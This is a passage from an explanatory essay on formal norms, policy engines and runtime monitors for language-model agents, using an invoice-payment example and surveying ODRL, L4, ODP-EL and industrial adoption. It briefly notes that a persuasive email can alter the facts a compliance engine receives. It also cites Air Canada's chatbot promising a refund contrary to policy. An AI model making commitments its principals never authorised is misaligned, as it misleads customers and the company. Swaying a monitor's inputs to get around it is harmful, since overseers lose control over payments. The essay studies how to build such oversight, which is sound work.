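A third possibility is to tell the agent what to do next. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model verifier reads the policy and the conversation before each of the agent's replies to a user. It compares them with a graph of the required steps, finds the first step the agent has not completed, and names the action that would complete it. After an unapproved payment, it could remind the invoice agent to notify the officer. However, the verifier uses the same model as the agent, so both may misread a policy in the same way. An obligation manager could send the same reminder from its list of open duties without interpreting the policy again.

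### Who writes the rules and supplies the facts?

Someone has to write the engine's rules in a formal language. The errors in *DeonticBench* suggest that a company should not leave this entirely to a language model. But the test was harder than the company's task in one respect, because the models had to translate the rules again for every case. A company can translate N1 to N6 once, have a person check the result, and use it for every invoice.

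The choice of formal language also matters. Prolog has no operator for obligation, so a programmer has to decide how to represent a duty that follows a violation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses a theorem prover to check a language model's reasoning under a deontic logic that the user selects, such as Carmo and Jones's.

Once the rules and facts are complete, a language model may apply them as accurately as a separate engine. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compared an answer set program, a simple heuristic and a language model on 20 scenarios, with full tool descriptions and complete policies, and each classified all 20 correctly. The test was small, and its designers wrote the scenarios together with the rules, but it suggests that for simple policies the main difficulty is supplying the facts. Even when the answers are the same, an engine is cheaper to run, and a persuasive email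 cannot change its rules.

An email can still change the facts that the engine receives. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies by the information that a monitor needs to check them:

- The current tool call alone, such as a limit on the size of a payment.
- Data from earlier in the run, such as whether the recipient's account number appeared on an invoice.
- The timing of earlier events, as in N2.
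- The meaning of free text, such as whether a notice to the officer is clear and honest.

Temporal formulas can express the first three kinds but not the last. If approvals arrive as emails, N1 also depends on the meaning of text, and the company will probably use a language model to label them. The engine then relies on the model's judgement as an input. This is still better than leaving the whole decision to the agent, because a different model can do the labelling and the log can show which email was labelled. For payments, it is safer to accept approvals only through a form that records who gave them.

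The invoice agent should probably use both a model and a separate engine. The engine should refuse payments that violate N1 and keep the list of open duties, while the model interprets the invoices and writes the notices. The norms should also stay in the model's instructions, as in the FORGE experiment, so that the agent seldom tries to make a payment that the engine has to refuse. If the agent misses the deadline in N2, the engine can alert the finance officer, who then learns of the payment anyway. An alert is a weaker substitute when the duty is to correct a false ledger entry, because someone still has to correct it.

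## Why have these formalisms seen little industrial use?

Researchers on normative multi-agent systems had designed engines that keep a list of open duties well before language models could call tools, but few companies seem to have adopted them. The evidence is mostly indirect, because surveys of agent systems covered platforms and programming languages, not norms.

### What the surveys counted

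In 2008, Virginia and Frank Dignum surveyed 25 agent projects, most of them at universities. Winikoff revisited their figures in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (2012). Ten of the projects used no agent platform, and none used Jason, the programming language in JaCaMo. Fourteen used no agent-oriented design method. One used OperA, Virginia Dignum's method for describing an organisation by its roles and their norms. This is the survey's closest figure to a count of projects with explicit norms, but it is only a rough guide, because four projects didn't name their method and some of the other methods, such as Gaia, also allow organisational rules.

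Winikoff also read the application papers from AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. None of the seven full papers from 2012 used an agent programming language or design method. The applications he mentions include scheduling coast guard patrols with game theory and saving energy with Markov decision processes. These tasks needed coordination, but not agents that reason about their goals or norms. The number of companies sponsoring the conference fell from seven in 2007 to none in 2012, although Winikoff notes that the financial crisis may explain some of the decline.

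Other reviews show the same trend. In 2008, *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies* found that companies were strongly involved but had not fully exploited the concepts researchers developed. According to *A Review of Platforms for the Development of Agent Systems* (2020), interest fell after 2005 and developers more or less abandoned most of the earlier platforms.

Wrona, Ganzha and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Multi-Agent Platform Usability for Industrial-Grade Applications*, see little change in industrial acceptance since 2005. They cite a survey of 152 applications, 46 of which had reached operational use. The 89 applications they describe as confirmed active are actually those for which developers returned a fact sheet. Their own examples include ship scheduling, the exchange of insurance information and a control system for a German waste incineration plant, and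 none of their short descriptions of these examples mentions norms.

So agent platforms have seen little industrial use. The only evidence that the same is true of explicit norms is the lack of reports, and a company could have written norms into one of those 46 systems without any survey recording it.

### ODRL

Norms have seen more industrial use outside agent platforms. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a language for policies about digital content and data, began in the early 2000s as a way to state what the buyer of a song or film may do with it. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, reports that the mobile phone industry included version 1.1 in its specifications for managing digital rights. Version 2.2, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made an official Recommendation in 2018, added prohibitions and obligations,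 and people now also use ODRL for data-sharing agreements.

In version 2.2, a prohibition can have a "remedy", which is a duty that arises if someone does what the policy prohibits. A shortened policy for N1 and N2 might look like this:

```
"prohibition": [{
  "target": "company-account",
  "action": "payWithoutApproval",
  "remedy": [{"action": "inform", "informedParty": "finance-officer"}]
}]
```

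The company would have to define "payWithoutApproval" itself and add the deadline as a constraint, but this is still a contrary-to-duty norm in a published web standard. The specification treats a prohibition as "not infringed" once the violator has fulfilled all its remedies. As with weak compliance, a program that reports only this final state gives the same result for R2 (pay, notify) as for R1 (approve, pay).

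ODRL got this far without a formal semantics. De Vos and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar's four organisers call policy technology a case where "engineering has gotten ahead of science", and give ODRL as their example. They said this to frame the seminar, which did not establish it. They also say that ODRL is gaining traction, but give no figures for its use.

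According to the seminar's working group on standards, ODRL 1.1 was clear enough without a formal semantics that different companies' products had few, if any, problems working together. Version 2.2 was more difficult because prohibitions and obligations made policies more ambiguous. Some requirements also appear only in the English text of the standard. For example, a policy must contain at least one rule, but the machine-readable definition of the language doesn't enforce this. A W3C community group has been drafting a formal semantics since 2021 but had not finished by the time of the seminar. The working group suggested that W3C might set up a new group to produce a simplified version of ODRL 2.2.

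### Compliance checkers, contracts and an ISO standard

Governatori and his colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, built Regorous, a tool for checking business processes. A company supplies a diagram of a process, with notes on what each task makes true. The tool follows the possible paths through the diagram and uses defeasible deontic logic to determine which obligations are in force at each task and whether the company has fulfilled, violated or compensated for them. The researchers and a company subject to Australia's consumer code for telecommunications tried the tool on complaint handling under that code. The trial was realistic, but it doesn't show that companies use such tools routinely.

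L4 is a language for writing laws and contracts as programs, developed mainly at Singapore Management University. A rule in L4 names a party, what the party must do and a time limit. The keyword HENCE introduces what follows if the party complies, and LEST what follows if it doesn't. N2 would fit after a LEST. L4 shows that a language for programmers can include deadlines and contrary-to-duty norms without much logical notation, but it is still closer to a research project than an industrial standard.

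*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) applies an older standard to AI agents. The standard, ODP-EL, is an ISO language for describing how the parts of an enterprise work together. It represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions as tokens called burdens, permits and embargoes, which people and programs can hold. N1 would be an embargo, N3 a permit, and an unapproved payment would create a burden to notify the finance officer.

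Tokens make delegation easy to follow because the system records the transfer when a holder passes a burden to someone else. In Milosevic and Rabhi's main example, a hospital system matches patients to clinical trials. An embargo prevents any AI from enrolling a patient, and a physician has the burden of deciding. If the staff changes, the burden can move to another physician. Legal responsibility always stays with a person or an organisation, even if a program holds the token.

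XMPRO has adopted these ideas in its industrial multi-agent systems under the name "Rules of Engagement". Milosevic and Rabhi call this an "early production effort" and say it shows that the approach is viable in practice. That conclusion is generous for an early effort, and Milosevic, who also works for a company named Deontik, may have an interest in reaching it. Still, this is one of the few reports of deontic concepts in a commercial agent product.

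### Reasons with direct evidence

The small market for agent platforms is well documented, and Wrona and colleagues offer an explanation for it. Research software usually stops at a validated prototype because researchers can publish without going further. Companies need automated testing, monitoring and frequent updates, which most agent platforms support poorly. Because the platforms have few industrial users, developers have little reason to improve them, so the platforms continue to attract few users.

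Unfamiliar programming languages also limit industrial use. When Wrona and colleagues chose three platforms that seemed best suited to industry, they excluded JaCaMo, the platform whose organisational model includes norms, because it requires an agent-oriented language instead of a common one.

Weak agent platforms cannot fully explain the limited industrial use, because norms don't need an agent platform and a monitor can read the log of any program. The parts of the field closest to norms were also unfinished. Winikoff wrote in 2012 that work on commitments, organisations and roles was "not ready for real use on real applications".

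The effort of writing formal rules is another documented obstacle, and some of the best evidence comes from people who favoured norms. Julian Padget and Harko Verhagen told the Dagstuhl seminar that they had long believed norms were the right technology for capturing human requirements. They now find norms precise but "brittle, hard to write and hard(er) to maintain". They propose using the values of a system's users to guide how norms are written, which may help with deciding what to write but means that those values must be modelled too.

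People also disagree about what the formal rules should be. The seminar's standards group points out that translating a law into ODRL always involves interpreting it, so two translators may produce different results. In Governatori's small privacy act example, he and his critics wrote very different formulas for the same three sections. The group mentions one remedy, in which a legislature publishes a formal version as an annex to the law. That version would have legal authority, though courts might still have to decide what its terms mean.

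Companies evidently accept the high cost of formalising rules when the benefit is large enough. Timotheus Kampik of the software company SAP told the seminar that enforcing and verifying compliance is already one of the main uses of business rule engines. But he said people still handle exceptions, decide when to break a norm deliberately, and change norms that no longer work.

Kampik's account supports a third explanation, that simple gates met most needs. If software can refuse a forbidden payment and a person can handle anything unusual, a company gains little from a logic for reasoning about violations. The history of ODRL also supports this explanation, because permissions alone were enough to control access to content. The claim that gates reduced demand for deontic logic is still an inference. Kampik also says that human handling of exceptions is expensive and causes conflicts, so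 the need may have existed without a product to meet it.

### Reasons that remain inferences

Closed systems may have made norms unnecessary. A company that writes every program in a system can usually make a violation impossible, or treat it as a bug and fix it. ODRL fits this explanation fairly well. A phone could refuse to play a song without a licence, so early policies needed little beyond permissions. When one organisation sends data to another, it cannot control what happens on the recipient's computers, so duties and remedies become more useful. The explanation is weaker for other business relationships, because companies have always dealt with suppliers and customers they could not control, and they relied on contracts and lawyers but rarely on formal norms.

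There is no agreed deontic logic, as the competing answers to Chisholm's puzzle show, but it is unclear whether this has limited industrial use. People adopted ODRL without any formal logic, which is evidence that it has not. A shared logic probably matters more as policies become more complicated. Two programs can easily give the same answer about whether a policy permits copying a file, but they may give different answers about whether a late remedy cancels a violation or which of two conflicting duties prevails.

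The idea that model checkers drew work towards temporal logic has the least support. Governatori suggested it about researchers, not companies. Winikoff lists model checking among the techniques that the agent community still had to develop for its own systems, so it was hardly mature enough to have displaced norms. He also gives an example of a requirement that temporal logic handles poorly. "The package is eventually delivered" is too weak, because customers want it reasonably soon, and too strong, because the closure of an important bridge may prevent delivery. A norm with a deadline and an exception would be closer to what the delivery company means.

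These formalisms have probably seen little industrial use because formal norms took a lot of work to write and the systems companies were building seldom needed what norms provide beyond a gate.

### Which reasons apply to language-model agents?

Language-model agents change the benefits of these formalisms more than the costs. The argument from closed systems is now much weaker because a designer cannot list everything such an agent might do, as the Philadelphia case showed. A company can still regiment an agent's payments, but not whether it sends an honest notice.

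The lack of agent platforms is no longer an obstacle either. Companies now build agents with newer frameworks, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, so a norm monitor has to work with those instead of requiring its own platform. Gates do little about omitted duties, and Kampik's division of labour may become impractical because, if an agent processes thousands of invoices a day, even a small share of unusual cases could be more than a finance officer can examine.

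Formalising rules has become easier. Ken Satoh, who builds planning systems with legal and ethical rules, told the seminar that domain experts and developers find logic programs hard to understand. He proposed that developers write rules in ordinary language and use a language model to translate them into a logic program, then translate the program's results back. Antoine Zimmermann, another participant, warned that language models misinterpret regulations and invent things when translating them. Someone therefore still has to check the logic program, but a person who can read only the English version cannot do this, and a second translation by the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

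Disagreement about logic may matter more than before, because agents from different companies increasingly deal with each other. Suppose a supplier's agent promises a delivery by Friday, and it arrives on Monday with a discount. The buyer's agent may record a violation, while the supplier's agent records that the discount made up for the delay. Simon Steyskal of Siemens described a similar need in his talk on industrial data exchanges where agents interact without a central authority. He proposed combining ODRL with SHACL, a W3C language for checking the structure of data. The open problems he listed include formal semantics, constraints involving time, and conflicts between policies. Deontic logicians have studied these problems for decades, so industry may be starting to need their work.

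Even with a shared logic, companies would have to agree on how its terms map to their data. The standards group considers an ODRL rule that limits use of some content to ten hours. A SHACL check can test this easily if the data include a property for total usage time. But ODRL has only an abstract notion of metered time, so someone has to decide which property in each company's data corresponds to it. If one company counts paused playback and the other doesn't, they can both apply the rule correctly and disagree about whether it was broken.

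### Are the builders of new agents repeating old work?

Some researchers think that the builders of language-model agents are ignoring existing multi-agent research. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) warn of wasted effort and, quoting an earlier critic, of "reinventing the wheel". They consider "agentic AI" mostly a new name for an established field. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026) make the related argument that existing catalogues of designs for AI agents focus on prompting techniques or lack the rigour that companies need, and that ODP-EL can already represent roles, duties and delegation.

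The complaint that others reinvent agent research is older than language-model agents. In 2012, Winikoff said that researchers on service-oriented computing tended to reinvent what the agent community had already developed. Since the complaint has recurred, agent researchers might ask why others find their results so hard to use.

The Dagstuhl working group on "social agentic systems" argues more specifically that current agents lack explicit representations of norms and commitments, which multi-agent researchers have studied for 40 years. It cites Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could apply for a refund, contrary to the airline's policy. It suggests storing such commitments in a database. A program could then check each new promise against company policy before the customer sees it, or at least record that the airline now owes something.

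This is a good use of an old idea, but some of the group's other evidence is out of date. To show that agents perform much worse than people, the group cites results for GPT-4 and Claude 3, which current models have far surpassed. The claim that agents have "no form of social awareness" was also too strong, since a language model can recognise a promise or a rule in a conversation even if no database stores it.

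Multi-agent research also solved only part of the problem. Researchers had worked out how to represent a commitment, detect a violation and apply a sanction, but they had not shown that companies could write and maintain large sets of norms at a reasonable cost. Builders who ignore the older work risk repeating its conceptual mistakes, such as treating permission and power as the same thing, but there was no finished product for them to install.

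### Are instructions in English enough?

One could go further and argue that language models make formal norms unnecessary. Bădică and colleagues say that the main obstacle for older knowledge-based systems was collecting rules from experts by hand. A language model needs much less of this work because it can use existing documents, such as a staff manual. It can also handle cases that no rule covers, where a rule-based system may fail.

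An example from the Dagstuhl working group, meant to support explicit norms, helps make this case. Two researchers plan to share a taxi to the seminar on a Sunday evening. One works at a university whose staff must take the train for trips under 700 km. Her train is late, and the taxi service closes at 20:00. The group's imagined agent decides against a flight because it would break the university's rule, be uncomfortable and waste public money. It then phones the taxi company and negotiates a later pickup. Only the train rule is in the agent's formal list of norms. A language model supplies the other two considerations at run time, and it could have read the train rule in English too.

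Formal norms can contain vague terms, such as "emergency", so the usual reply that English is too vague can also apply to them. A formal norm is a hard guardrail only if software enforces it, and a duty such as N2 remains soft in any language. A slide in Chopra's *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI* therefore draws too simple a contrast between formal norms, which it says provide "hard guardrails", and natural language, which it says is ambiguous and provides only soft ones.

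A better reason to keep some norms formal is that checking them produces the same result each time. Two companies that share a log and a formal rule, and agree on the labels, will compute the same list of violations. Two language models reading an English contract may produce different lists, and neither company has much reason to accept the result from the other's model. This hardly matters for a travel assistant, because the researcher can correct a bad decision. It matters more for invoices, where an auditor may ask a year later why the system recorded one payment as a violation and not another.
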